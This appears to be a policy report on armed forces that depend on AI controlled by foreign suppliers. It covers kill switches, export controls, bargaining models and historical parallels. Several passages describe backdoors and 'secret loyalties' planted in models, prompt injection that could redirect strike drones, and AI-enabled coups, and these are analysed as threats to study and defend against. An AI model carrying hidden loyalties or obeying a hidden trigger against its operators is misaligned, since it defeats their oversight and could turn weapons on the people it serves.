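# Armed forces that depend on AI systems controlled by a foreign power

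## What it means to control a force that runs on AI

Many armed forces use AI to sort intelligence, pick out targets, steer drones and plan operations, and many get at least part of that technology from abroad. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to stop every foreign national from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut both models down for everybody, and government users in allied countries lost access without warning (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The order concerned commercial models and did not disarm any military, but it raises the question of who controls an armed force when a foreign power has partial control of its AI.

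A rifle needs little from its maker once sold, but an AI system usually continues to depend on things such as updates, fresh data or a connection to outside servers. Each dependency gives someone outside the army leverage over it. In this report, the *supplier* is the company that makes or runs a system, together with the government whose law can bind that company. The *buyer* is the state whose armed forces use the system.

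### The layers of an AI-run force

The most basic layer of an AI system is its chips, because training and running a model take very large calculations that need specialised processors. Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. Either company can refuse to sell, and a government that licenses exports can block sales. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. A buyer that is cut off feels the loss over months or years, because the chips it already has keep running but age, and it cannot expand. A cloud company can cut off rented computing power the same day by closing the customer's account. According to Gupta's *What Middle Powers Risk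 When AI Goes to War* (2026), 90% of India's AI computing runs on American servers.

*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. Many developers keep the weights private and let customers send requests to the model over the internet through a programming interface (API). Stanford HAI found that 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 reached users this way. A developer can withdraw such a model within hours. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on 12 June and announced the shutdown the same day. When a developer publishes the weights, the model is called *open-weight*, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded. The developer or its government can only withhold the next version. Woodward and Rogoyski note that losing access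 to new versions is a real risk for states that treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American pressure.

A supplier can use software updates to change a system that the buyer already has. If the supplier stops sending updates, the system keeps working at first but gets worse over weeks or years as flaws go unrepaired. An altered update can change the system's behaviour as soon as the buyer installs it. A buyer cannot easily write its own updates without the source code, the human-readable text of the programs. Gupta gives the example of India's French-made Rafale fighters. France kept the source code for the radar, the mission computer and the electronic warfare suite, so India needs French authorisation for any substantive change, including fitting its own weapons.

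*Mission data* are the regularly updated files that a weapon's software uses to recognise threats and targets and choose a response. The best-known example is the American F-35 fighter. Whoever compiles the files can stop sending them or leave information out. If the updates stop, the aircraft can still fly, but its information about the enemy dates from the last file. How soon this makes it less effective depends on how often the enemy changes its radars and jammers.

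Communications can fail fastest. A satellite operator can cut a link or decline to switch it on over an area, as Ukraine's forces have learned with SpaceX's Starlink network. A drone that relies on a remote pilot or on a model running on a distant server then becomes useless almost immediately, but one that carries its own model may still finish its task.

Cutting off spare parts is at the slow end. The manufacturer and the government that licenses its exports can both do it, but a force with full stores may notice nothing for months, and after that it loses machines gradually as it strips some to repair others. Cutting off people falls somewhere in between, because complex systems often need the manufacturer's technicians, whom the supplier can call home in days. The June order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from the two models. The buyer's soldiers and officers are the only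 layer that no supplier provides, and a force that needs fewer of them depends more on the other layers.

### Four things a supplier can do

*Denial* means stopping a system or service from working, either at once or by withholding what it needs. It requires the least access, since a supplier can refuse to ship parts or chips without any way into the buyer's systems.

Public debate tends to reduce denial to the *kill switch*, a built-in means of disabling a system remotely and at once. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, applies the phrase to the June order, although nobody had built a switch. The government sent a letter that relied on export-control law, and the company stopped serving the models. The difference between a built-in switch and other means of denial matters more for weapons. A hidden switch needs some path for the signal, the buyer's engineers can look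 for it, and its discovery would hurt the manufacturer's other sales. A supplier that withholds parts instead leaves nothing for those engineers to find. A buyer whose inspection finds no switch therefore still knows very little about whether the supplier could ground its fleet over a year. Gupta also describes a "soft kill switch", in which the supplier slows a service down, lets its accuracy slip or substitutes an older model, and can plausibly deny having done so. She gives no instance of a government doing this to an army, but a buyer would struggle to prove one.

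*Restriction* means that the supplier lets the system work only in certain places, for certain tasks or under certain rules. The June episode went from denial to restriction within weeks. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and Fable then returned to the public with tighter safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) dates Fable's return to 30 June, while Woodward and Rogoyski date it to 1 July. To restrict a system, the supplier needs some control over how it operates. It can change the settings on a hosted service, but for a delivered product it has to build the limit in beforehand or write it into the contract. A model trained to decline certain requests keeps that restriction wherever it is used, and Gupta points out that a buyer may not be able to know what a system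 was designed to refuse.

*Observation* means that the supplier learns what the buyer's forces see, plan or do through the system. This requires data to flow back to the supplier, so it learns nothing from a weapon that never connects to it. A hosted model sends data back by default, because every request passes through computers that the supplier runs or rents. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customers' data for Fable to study attempts to get round its safeguards. Military networks also give suppliers access to data by design. Tom Barton, an analyst at the intelligence firm Janes, says in Gulf News' *Who controls the battlefield as AI transforms modern warfare?* that companies ideally need some access to confidential data to deliver a "networked battlefield".

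The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a similar pair of powers before the current generation of AI. States at the hubs of financial and internet networks can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or monitor the traffic, which they call the panopticon effect. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the argument to AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services they run on.

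*Redirection*, in which the supplier makes the system act against its buyer's orders or interests, goes beyond anything in that scheme. It also demands the most of the supplier, which must be able to change the system's behaviour before delivery or through an update, trigger the change at the right moment, and hide it from the buyer's testers, who may have had years to look. The method usually suggested is a *backdoor*, meaning hidden behaviour or access that only someone who knows the trigger can use.

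Of the four kinds of control, denial needs the least access, followed by restriction, observation and then redirection. The order of restriction and observation isn't firm. On a hosted service, observation may take no more effort than restriction, whereas a weapon delivered with built-in limits may never send its maker any data.

### Companies, governments, allies and rivals

The company and its government can disagree. Anthropic complied with the June order but said publicly that it disagreed with it and thought the government's concern was a misunderstanding. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Lawyers cited by Woodward and Rogoyski called the order the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running model. Until then, foreigners'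 remote use of American software services had not generally counted as an export.

Governments can also ask companies to withhold a service. Gupta reports that during the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, the imaging company Planet Labs withheld its satellite pictures of the region at the White House's request. She also points to China's National Intelligence Law, which compels domestic companies to cooperate with the security services, and the American CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that American companies store anywhere in the world.

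Gupta goes further and argues that the American AI industry and the US military are on the way to becoming a single system. The June dispute does not fit that claim well, because the company objected in public. Whether the company and its government are separate hardly matters to a buyer on the day of a cut-off, but it matters when the buyer signs a contract, because a contract can bind the company but will not normally stop its government. It can even be hard to tell which government has control. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. They link companies with headquarters in Switzerland to nine positions in the chain, but production in Switzerland to only one. They caution that neither a headquarters nor a factory establishes government control by itself.

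Relying on an ally carries different risks from relying on a rival, though the distinction is not clear-cut. An ally shares most of the buyer's enemies and loses something if the buyer's forces fail, so it is more likely to deny or restrict access when the two governments disagree about a particular war or policy. A buyer that relies on a rival has to take observation and redirection seriously from the start. Yet the June order initially made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be shut off overnight, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, judged that the cut-off had hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans. Satellite navigation offers an older parallel. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service afterwards. Russia and China built their own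 systems, and so did Europe, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

A state may also obtain a system without the supplier's consent. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives a median estimate equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2025, about a third of China's total computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The holder of a smuggled chip has no contract that the supplier can cancel, but also no claim on repairs or support. US policymakers are also looking at ways to verify where chips are, which would give the US government some ability to monitor hardware it never agreed to sell. Chinese customers also rent computing power outside China, which American rules generally permit, according to Epoch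 AI. This access is far easier to cut off than a smuggled chip.

### Concentration

*Concentration* means that many armies rely on few suppliers. One decision in Washington or Beijing can then affect many forces at once, and a buyer that drops one company may find that the alternatives answer to the same government. Two enemies may even share a supplier. Gupta imagines a border dispute in which both armies depend on the same cloud company. The company's board could sway the result through its decisions about service, and no treaty would oblige it to stay neutral.

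Most of the figures in circulation come from Epoch AI. Its newest series uses customs records to estimate where AI chips ended up. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds the share for the latest half-year. The AI Index also takes its count of models from Epoch's database, as it stood on 12 February 2026.

| What is counted | Period | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
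| AI computing power, by where the chips ended up | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| Newly acquired AI computing power | First half of 2026 | 78% | Not given | 何 |
| Performance of large computing clusters | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
| Notable AI models released | 2025 | 50 | 30 | Stanford HAI |

Woodward and Rogoyski, like many others, put the two countries' combined share of the relevant computing power at about 90%, which matches the May 2025 cluster figures. The newer series totals about 82%, but it measures something different, so the lower total is not evidence that other countries are catching up.

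Ownership of the world's AI computing power is more lopsided than its location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of it at the end of 2025. Chinese companies held just over 5% by Epoch AI's count, which leaves out smuggled chips. Three of the 60 largest AI data centres were in China in July 2026 (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*).

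The American lead in models is smaller. Epoch picks "notable" models by hand, for technical advances, historical importance or citations, and keeps adding to the list. The web version of Stanford HAI's AI Index chapter gives 59 American models and 35 Chinese ones for the same year, which barely changes the ratio. Stanford HAI also reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one in quality by only 2.7% in March 2026. All these numbers describe large commercial systems, so they are relevant to an army that uses such models for intelligence or planning, but hardly to a drone whose small guidance model runs on a cheap chip.

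### The kinds of evidence

Political theory can explain why it should matter that soldiers can refuse an order and machines may not be able to, but it cannot establish that any supplier has exploited this. Bargaining models estimate how much influence a supplier should gain by threatening to withdraw support, given assumptions about the buyer's alternatives. Evidence on whether governments make such threats, and whether they work, comes from the history of arms supply, which mostly concerns weapons with far less software. Technical and contractual documents specify what weapons now in service need from their suppliers, and the war in Ukraine shows what happens when forces lose a service in combat. Disputes over AI models and cloud services show who gives way when a company and a defence ministry disagree.

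Much of that material concerns denial and restriction. More direct evidence on redirection comes from laboratories and inspections. Researchers plant hidden behaviour in AI models and check whether tests can find it, while inspectors take apart foreign-made robots and drones to look for undisclosed access. Experiments can show that a method works, and inspections can show that someone left a way in, but neither can show that a supplier intends to use it. Buyers' spending and contracts show what governments will pay to keep control, whether or not their fears are justified.

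## The political argument: soldiers can refuse, and machines obey whoever controls them

The worry about foreign-made AI in armies joins two old ideas to a newer one. The old ideas are that rulers need the consent of the people who fight for them, and that soldiers who answer to somebody else endanger the state that uses them. The newer one is that machines can take the soldiers' place and have no consent to withhold. As an argument, it goes like this:

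1. A government that uses force needs agents to carry it out. Someone or something has to stand guard, fly the aircraft and fire the weapons.
2. Human agents can refuse orders, desert or change sides, so anyone who commands them needs their cooperation.
3. An automated agent does what its controller has arranged for it to do. The controller is whoever can set or change its behaviour.
4. A state that replaces soldiers with machines therefore moves power from the soldiers to the controller.
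5. If the controller is in another country, so is the power.

Soldiers have two kinds of power over their commander. They can desert, which takes force away from the commander, or change sides, which also gives that force to someone else. A foreign supplier that can switch off an army's drones has something like the power to desert. To have the power to change sides, it would need to be able to turn the drones against their owner, which takes much deeper access. The argument is considerably easier to defend when it claims only that the supplier can switch the drones off.

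### Machiavelli on other people's armies

Niccolò Machiavelli's *The Prince* (written around 1513; English edition of 1916) contains the classic warning against relying on other people's soldiers. When he wrote it, Italian states mostly hired their troops, and French, Spanish and Swiss armies had overrun Italy. Machiavelli distinguished a ruler's own soldiers from mercenaries, who fight for pay, and from auxiliaries, whom another ruler lends and still commands.

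Machiavelli argues in chapter 12 of *The Prince* that mercenaries fight badly. Their pay is too small to make them willing to die for an employer, so they serve happily only until war comes. He thinks a good mercenary captain is no safer than a bad one, because a good captain has ambitions of his own. Milan hired Francesco Sforza against Venice, and he beat the Venetians at Caravaggio in 1448, then joined them against Milan. Florence hired Pagolo Vitelli to take Pisa, and he failed. If he had succeeded, Machiavelli thought, the Florentines would have had to keep him, since they could not have resisted him as an enemy, and keeping him would have meant obeying him.

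Machiavelli considered auxiliaries more dangerous than mercenaries. An employer recruits mercenaries from different places, pays them and appoints their commander, who needs time to gain enough authority to do harm. Auxiliaries arrive as a single body that already obeys someone else: "they are all united, all yield obedience to others". He argued that a ruler who relies on them is ruined if they lose and becomes their captive if they win, and that the danger grows with their skill. In one of his examples, the emperor of Constantinople sent ten thousand Turkish soldiers into Greece against his neighbours, and they would not leave when the war ended.

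A fleet of drones that runs one company's model resembles both mercenaries and auxiliaries. The buyer pays for it under a contract, as Florence paid its mercenary captains. But every copy of the model has the same training and can receive the same updates, so the fleet is as united as any auxiliary corps, and nobody needs time to win its loyalty. As with auxiliaries, the danger grows with quality, because a buyer will hand more of its defence to a system that works well.

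Machiavelli's history is less convincing than his reasoning. He chose his cases selectively and explained away those that went against him. Florence had enlarged its territory with hired captains who never seized power, which Machiavelli put down to luck. He wrote that nobody could prove whether one of them, the Englishman John Hawkwood, was faithful, since Hawkwood did not conquer. By that standard, hardly any record of loyal service could count against the theory. Machiavelli did identify a real difficulty, though, because a supplier that has never had a strong reason to betray a buyer has not yet shown that it wouldn't.

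In the example that fits AI best, France was weakened by depending on foreign soldiers, without any betrayal. Charles VII organised a national cavalry and infantry. His son Louis XI abolished the infantry and hired Swiss soldiers, and the French cavalry grew so used to fighting beside them that, in Machiavelli's view, France could neither beat the Swiss nor win without them. An army that leaves its planning or flying to software can lose practice in the same way. Machiavelli thought a wise prince would rather lose with his own troops than win with someone else's. Few governments under attack would take that advice, which is one reason they keep buying foreign weapons.

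### Soldiers' consent as a check on rulers

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the best-known statement of the claim that rulers need their soldiers' consent in his essay *Of the First Principles of Government*. He reasoned that force is always on the side of the governed, so governments can rely only on opinion, meaning people's belief that a government is useful or has a right to rule. He applied this to tyrants too, writing that a Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

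A guard who refuses to fight because he expects the emperor to lose constrains him as much as one who refuses on moral grounds. Jordan's *The Deepest Check to Despotism* argues for a stronger, moral claim, that the personal conscience of soldiers is the deepest check on a despot. His evidence is that despots have often recruited guards from outside the society they ruled, such as the Swiss regiments of the French kings, the Ottoman janissaries and the Mamluks of Ayyubid Egypt. These men were loyal to their paymaster and had few ties to the public. Jordan sees an army of machines as the furthest extension of this practice.

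Jordan's list is good evidence that rulers feared refusal, but it doesn't establish how often soldiers refused. One of his examples, the Mamluks, supports Hume. They had opinions of their own, and in 1250 they overthrew the dynasty that had imported them. Jordan also predicts that states will never allow fully autonomous military robots, for fear that the robots might refuse orders. That treats autonomy as the ability to disobey. Armies usually call a machine autonomous if it carries out a task unsupervised, and such a machine can be perfectly obedient.

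Human Rights Watch (2012), campaigning for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, argued that such weapons could not feel the compassion that stops some soldiers from killing civilians, and that autocrats could use them against their own people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Ferguson (2025) cites, believes that autonomous machines could behave more ethically in battle than human soldiers. The two views are compatible, because machines might kill fewer civilians than frightened or vengeful soldiers when their commander wants to respect the laws of war, and more when the commander does not.

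Human armies can also depend on foreigners to train, fund and arm them, but their soldiers can still choose a side when the foreigners leave. The Arab Legion, Jordan's army, had a British commander, John Glubb, until King Hussein dismissed him in 1956, and its soldiers stayed with the king. By contrast, a buyer that breaks with an AI supplier may be left with a system that it can neither run nor change.

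Few armies are close to replacing all their soldiers, and machines still need people to arm and repair them, any of whom can refuse. Some proposals aim to preserve that ability to refuse. The Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, an opinion piece, supports a US bill that would require meaningful human control of autonomous weapons. For five years, the bill would also require someone to verify AI-selected targets against a non-AI source. The writer wants protection for members of the armed forces who cannot in good conscience deploy such weapons.

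How much a human approver can check depends on time and information. Krishnan reports in *Cheap AI is causing a power shift in the world's militaries* that operators in a 2025 US Army exercise approved AI-assisted strikes in under 30 seconds. An approver who has half a minute and only the system's account of a target can still refuse, but will rarely have grounds to. The requirement for a source other than AI would give the approver some grounds for refusing.

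### AI-enabled coups

The fullest modern version of the argument is about domestic politics. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can run robots able to do a soldier's whole job. In April 2025 it described such AI as far beyond what existed then.

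They identify three risk factors. One is singular loyalty, where AI systems openly obey a single leader. In their example, an army facing a rival power rushes to buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Another is secret loyalty, where someone hides an allegiance in a system so that testers miss it. The head of an AI company could have AI workers build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to the systems they helped design, some of which might control weapons.

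The remaining factor is exclusive access, where a few people have much more capable AI than everyone else. They could use it to develop new weapons without human staff who might expose them, or to hack the robots that an army already has. The factors can reinforce each other. For instance, someone with exclusive access to the best AI could plant secret loyalties that nobody else can find.

A small part of an army can be enough for a coup. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions, and sometimes with far fewer soldiers: 150 in Gabon and 60 in Dahomey in the 1960s, and ten in Ghana in 1981. In the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained why to Daniel Filan, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so each tries to back whoever they expect the others to back. Plotters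 therefore capture a radio station and a few important buildings and announce that the army supports them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, the rest of the army soon joins them.

An automated force could make this easier. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with 10% of the machines secretly loyal to them, provided the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The Gabon case also shows the limits of a small force, because French troops put the president back in office within days. The plotters could win by getting other Gabonese soldiers to stand aside, but that did not give them control over a foreign army.

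Filan also asked why arms manufacturers don't use the fighter planes they build to stage coups. Davidson knew of no case. He pointed out that the weapons need soldiers, who are strongly committed to the rule of law, and that armies buy from many companies, which would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers. If one AI company gained a large lead and its models built everyone's weapons, companies would not need to collude.

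The report discusses foreign powers only briefly. Forethought lists foreign adversaries among those who might plant secret loyalties, for instance by hacking into a developer's systems, but considers the leaders of AI companies the greatest risk. A foreign supplier would not need to hack in, because it already has authorised access. For a state that imports its military AI, the company leaders Forethought worries about most are foreigners working under another government's law. That state is worse off than the countries Forethought mainly has in mind, which can at least inspect and regulate their own developers.

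### Whom a machine obeys

A machine can have several controllers. An officer gives it orders, and its owner can lock it in a hangar. The developer decides how it interprets orders and which ones it rejects, and may keep the ability to change this after delivery. If a foreign developer keeps no such ability and has hidden nothing in the system, its control is limited to the design choices it has already made. The argument that machines obey whoever controls them therefore concerns continuing access and hidden behaviour more than the country of manufacture.

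AI systems also don't reliably do what their buyer or supplier intends. Krishnan reports concern in US military research that attackers could redirect strike drones through prompt injection, in which carefully worded text or manipulated images make a model do something harmful. Such an attack takes control away from the buyer without necessarily giving it to the supplier, although the supplier probably knows the system's weaknesses best.

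Developers could instead build machines to obey the law, so that the machines replacing soldiers could also refuse illegal orders. Forethought recommends this, including autonomous systems that sometimes refuse even when a commander insists that an order is legal. It observes that today's military AI systems simply follow instructions and leave their human operators to judge legality. It also warns that a leader could search for a legal loophole that the AI would accept but human soldiers would never have taken seriously.

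An imported system may also follow the supplier's law rather than the buyer's. A supplier could train a model to comply with its own country's sanctions and accurately describe the model as law-abiding, but the buyer would be restricted by those sanctions. Contracts can restrict the buyer too. Forethought considers it a safeguard that a government cannot change an AI company's terms of service on its own, because this makes it harder for a would-be autocrat to remove limits on the army's AI. When the company is foreign, the same terms bind the buyer's legitimate government, which has less influence over the company than the supplier's own government does.

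A machine that obeys only its owner would suit a buyer better, but the buyer needs some reason to believe it has one. A seller can promise this in a contract without proving it, and a system with a secret loyalty would be designed to pass ordinary tests. Forethought wants independent auditors to have full access to a model's internals and training data, and ideally to the code that trained it. A foreign company has commercial reasons to refuse this access, and its government may have security reasons to forbid it. Experiments are needed to test whether such audits would find hidden behaviour.

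Buying from several suppliers gives some protection even when the buyer cannot verify any of them. Machiavelli described a similar check among mercenaries, where Sforza always had a rival company, the Bracceschi, against him, "so they watched each other". Forethought recommends using several independent providers for the same reason, but warns that different manufacturers may all rely on AI from one developer. If all the suppliers are from the same foreign country, the buyer is still exposed to that country's government.

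### When the controller is abroad

A president, as commander-in-chief, can openly demand singular loyalty from an army's robots. Davidson told Filan that such a leader might not need secret loyalties, and so could avoid the technical difficulty of hiding them. A foreign supplier would have to redirect the weapons secretly, because no buyer would knowingly accept systems that put another government's orders above its own.

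A small loyal force is also less useful to a foreign power. It can carry out a coup at home because officers will accept a new ruler if they think everyone else has. They have far less reason to accept a foreign enemy, and drones that suddenly fired on their own side would probably unite an army. The reasoning about coups does apply if the supplier backs a faction inside the country and either lends it part of the automated force or keeps the rest idle. Davidson mentioned to Filan the "banana republic" precedent, in which an American fruit company arranged a military coup in a poorer country for its own benefit. That company needed local soldiers, but a future company or its government might be able to use autonomous weapons instead.

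War between states is different again, because the supplier's government has its own armed forces. If those forces can win while the buyer's machines are out of action, the government doesn't need to turn the machines against the buyer. Denying the buyer use of them for a few days might be enough.

A supplier that redirected a force from abroad could do a lot of damage quickly, since distance makes little difference to sending a command. But it would struggle to hold territory unless it sent people or had allies on the spot. Drones cannot live off the land, as the Turkish troops who stayed in Greece could. Even after seizing a capital, the supplier would have to keep its robots charged, armed and repaired, and the depots are in the buyer's country, staffed by the buyer's people.

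The buyer also has physical possession of the machines, so it can remove a radio or ground a fleet well before any crisis. Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch under human control, hard-coded so that it doesn't depend on the AI behaving as intended. The switch is a defence against redirection if the buyer holds it, but a supplier that held it could disable the buyer's weapons.

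Possession helps much less against denial, because a drone in the buyer's hangar may still depend on a distant server. The buyer can guard against hostile commands by cutting the machine's connection to the supplier, but it then needs another way to get updates, and an update delivered by hand can also contain hidden behaviour. Possession also helps little if the buyer discovers the problem too late, since a swarm that attacked the buyer's own forces in mid-battle could do its damage in minutes.

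The buyer's remaining soldiers may be its best protection against redirection. A mostly human army with some foreign drones can shoot the drones down or fight on without them. This protection shrinks as machines replace soldiers, and a state that has disbanded its human units, as Louis XI disbanded his infantry, would need years to train new ones.

A supplier that turns a customer's weapons against that customer also hurts its own business. The customer will not trust it again, and other customers will search their own systems and look for alternatives. This is a strong reason to expect redirection to be rare, but it is weaker when a single use could decide a war that the supplier's government cares about more than exports. That government would give the order, while the company would bear most of the lost sales. Some betrayals might also go undetected, because a missed target can look like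 an ordinary error.

A supplier loses less trust when it denies or restricts access openly, which a government can justify by law, as Washington did with its June 2026 order, and can repeat. A supplier may also benefit from a threat without carrying it out. The gain depends on the buyer's alternatives, and researchers try to quantify this with bargaining models.

A foreign power may find it easier to control the advice a military receives than to control its weapons. Krishnan argues that when AI takes over the functions of a country's defence staff, decisions come to reflect the models more than the people using them. He writes that a military using another country's AI is "replacing its entire management team with foreign software", and compares this to countries that adopted the US dollar without becoming more independent. The comparison is loose, because an officer can ignore a model's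 recommendation, while a country that uses the dollar cannot set American interest rates.

The defences that work against hostile robots do little against bad advice. Forethought describes a scenario in which officers rely on a single AI system for strategy, and the person who controls it has every copy advise them to support a coup. A foreign supplier could try something similar without maintaining robots or holding territory. Having human soldiers would not protect the buyer much, because their commanders would be receiving the advice. Officers would immediately suspect a recommendation to surrender, but they would probably notice advice that was slightly too cautious against one particular opponent only if they could still do the analysis themselves.

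## How much power a supplier gains: bargaining models and scenarios

A supplier that can disable part of an army may get what it wants without doing so, because the buyer's government can work out how much harm a cut-off would do. Economists and political scientists studied such threats in trade and finance long before anyone asked about military AI, and their theories differ on how easily dependence turns into influence.

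### Unequal dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of how trade creates power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which drew on Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours to the south-east. Trade strengthens a country by supplying goods it needs for war, which Hirschman called the supply effect. Trade can also give one country power over another, because either government can stop it and the one that would suffer less can threaten to do so. This influence effect, as he called it, grows with how much the dependent country gains from the trade and with how long and painful it would be to adjust to losing it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, summarises the resulting strategy, in which a large state steers its trade toward smaller partners and then exploits the dependence it has created.

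Hirschman did not think that anyone had to plan this kind of dependence. German policy in southeastern Europe began before Hitler took power, because Germany and its neighbours all had debts and weak currencies. An army that buys foreign drones because they are cheap may become dependent in the same way, whatever the seller intended.

For military AI, the theory predicts the most influence where a small buyer relies on a large supplier for something it cannot replace before a crisis ends. It predicts much less influence over a buyer that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, since that buyer would lose only later versions in a cut-off. A supplier's government also has reason to prefer products that work badly with other suppliers' products, because the buyer then needs longer to adjust.

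In *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988), the political scientist Harrison Wagner argued that unequal dependence does not by itself give influence. A buyer that badly needs a product already pays a higher price for it. If the seller also wants a political favour, it has to give up something in return, and the two sides will agree to this only if both end up better off than they would by bargaining over price alone.

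In a hypothetical sale, an air-defence system is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the supplier 40 to provide. If the two sides split the gain of 60 equally, the price is 70. The supplier then asks for the buyer's vote at the United Nations, which is worth 10 to the supplier but would cost the buyer 20. A supplier strong enough to extract the vote would do better to raise the price by 15 instead, and the buyer would prefer that too. If the vote is worth 20 to the supplier and costs the buyer only 10, trading it raises the total gain to 70. An equal split then lowers the price to 55, so the supplier gets the vote by giving a discount of 15.

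Wagner's argument is a good reason to doubt that everyday dependence leads to political obedience. It is less reassuring about AI in wartime, because it treats each side as a single bargainer that negotiates over everything at once. With AI, a company sets prices to win customers, while its government makes the political demands. The buyer may be paying far less than the system would be worth to it in a war, and the supplier's government can threaten to take away that whole gain by refusing a licence. *Artificial Intelligence* describes something similar further up the supply chain, where a country with a near-monopoly on refining exercises its power through export licences rather than prices. Wagner accepted that a foreign supplier's bargaining power can exceed its market power when supplies are interrupted. He also accepted that impatience weakens a bargainer, and a government under attack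 is very impatient.

Hirschman also reconsidered his view in a 1978 essay. He argued that a dependent country focuses far more on an unequal relationship than the dominant country does, so it works harder to escape the relationship than the dominant country does to preserve it.

### Hubs that many countries share

Hirschman's theory is mainly about pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, studied the networks that connect many countries at once. New users tend to connect where others already have, so a few points in a network become hubs. SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange payments, connected about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank could hardly do international business without it. Governments found that they could use SWIFT, which nobody had designed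 as a political weapon, to watch payments and cut off banks they wanted to punish.

To exploit a hub in this way, a state needs physical or legal authority over it, and laws and agencies that let the state use that authority. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, so the United States could use it fully only when Europeans agreed. The United States could watch a great deal of internet traffic without anyone's agreement, because so much of it passed through American companies. Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, said of this, "This is a home game for us." But in 2019 Farrell and Newman thought that the United States lacked the domestic institutions to make its internet companies cut other states off.

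The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models suggests that this has changed for AI. Farrell and Newman's theory therefore predicts that a supplier state can both observe foreign armies and deny them service wherever they use hosted models or rented computing power from a few companies. The market seems likely to keep producing such hubs. *Artificial Intelligence* cites work by the economists Korinek and Vipra showing that economies of scale in computing power, data and talent push the market for large models toward concentration.

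The prediction is weaker for systems that aren't part of a network a government could exploit, such as a drone that carries its own small model and never connects to anything. Farrell and Newman also note that oil has no single point of control because many countries sell it. Some cheap drone components may be closer to oil than to SWIFT.

In Hirschman's theory, buying from a second supplier reduces the buyer's dependence, but in Farrell and Newman's it does so only if the second supplier's products don't rely on the same hub as the first's.

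Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponised interdependence as using a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. That advantage still has to change the other side's behaviour, and *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) argues that Farrell and Newman have no theory of how outside pressure becomes a policy decision inside the target. The paper proposes a formal model of that process and of how it changes once the target reacts. The lack of a theory matters in peacetime, when a buyer whose aircraft are grounded may become more stubborn. It matters less during a war, because a supplier that wants the buyer to lose a battle does not need the buyer's government to agree to anything.

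Measuring dependence is difficult too. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) estimates each country's power over every other with a model of sanctions that tracks what share of each industry's inputs comes from each seller. But shares of spending could mislead a defence ministry, because a mission data file may account for a tiny part of an aircraft's cost and still determine whether the aircraft survives.

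### A worked example

A calculation can show when a supplier decides the outcome of a war. In this invented case, a buyer has 40 units of force that it runs itself and 60 that depend on a foreign supplier's AI. Its rival has 65. The side with the larger total wins.

| Situation | Buyer | Rival | Buyer's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 100 | 65 | +35 |
| The supplier stops all 60 units at once | 40 | 65 | −25 |
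| The 60 units decay by 10% a month, after eight months | 65.8 | 65 | +0.8 |
| The same, after nine months | 63.2 | 65 | −1.8 |
| One of two equal suppliers withdraws | 70 | 65 | +5 |
| The supplier turns all 60 units over to the rival | 40 | 125 | −85 |

Instant denial turns the buyer's expected win into a loss. A supplier whose withdrawal would have this effect is a *pivotal supplier*. A supplier can provide a large share of the army without being pivotal. For example, a buyer with 70 units of its own would win without the supplier, and a buyer with only 60 units in total would lose even with it.

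If the supplier withholds parts and updates instead, the 60 units it provides might lose 10% of their remaining strength each month. After *n* months the buyer has 40 + 60 × 0.9ⁿ units, which falls below 65 in the ninth month. At 20% a month this happens in the fourth month, and at 5% in the eighteenth. A short war would end before withholding parts and updates had much effect.

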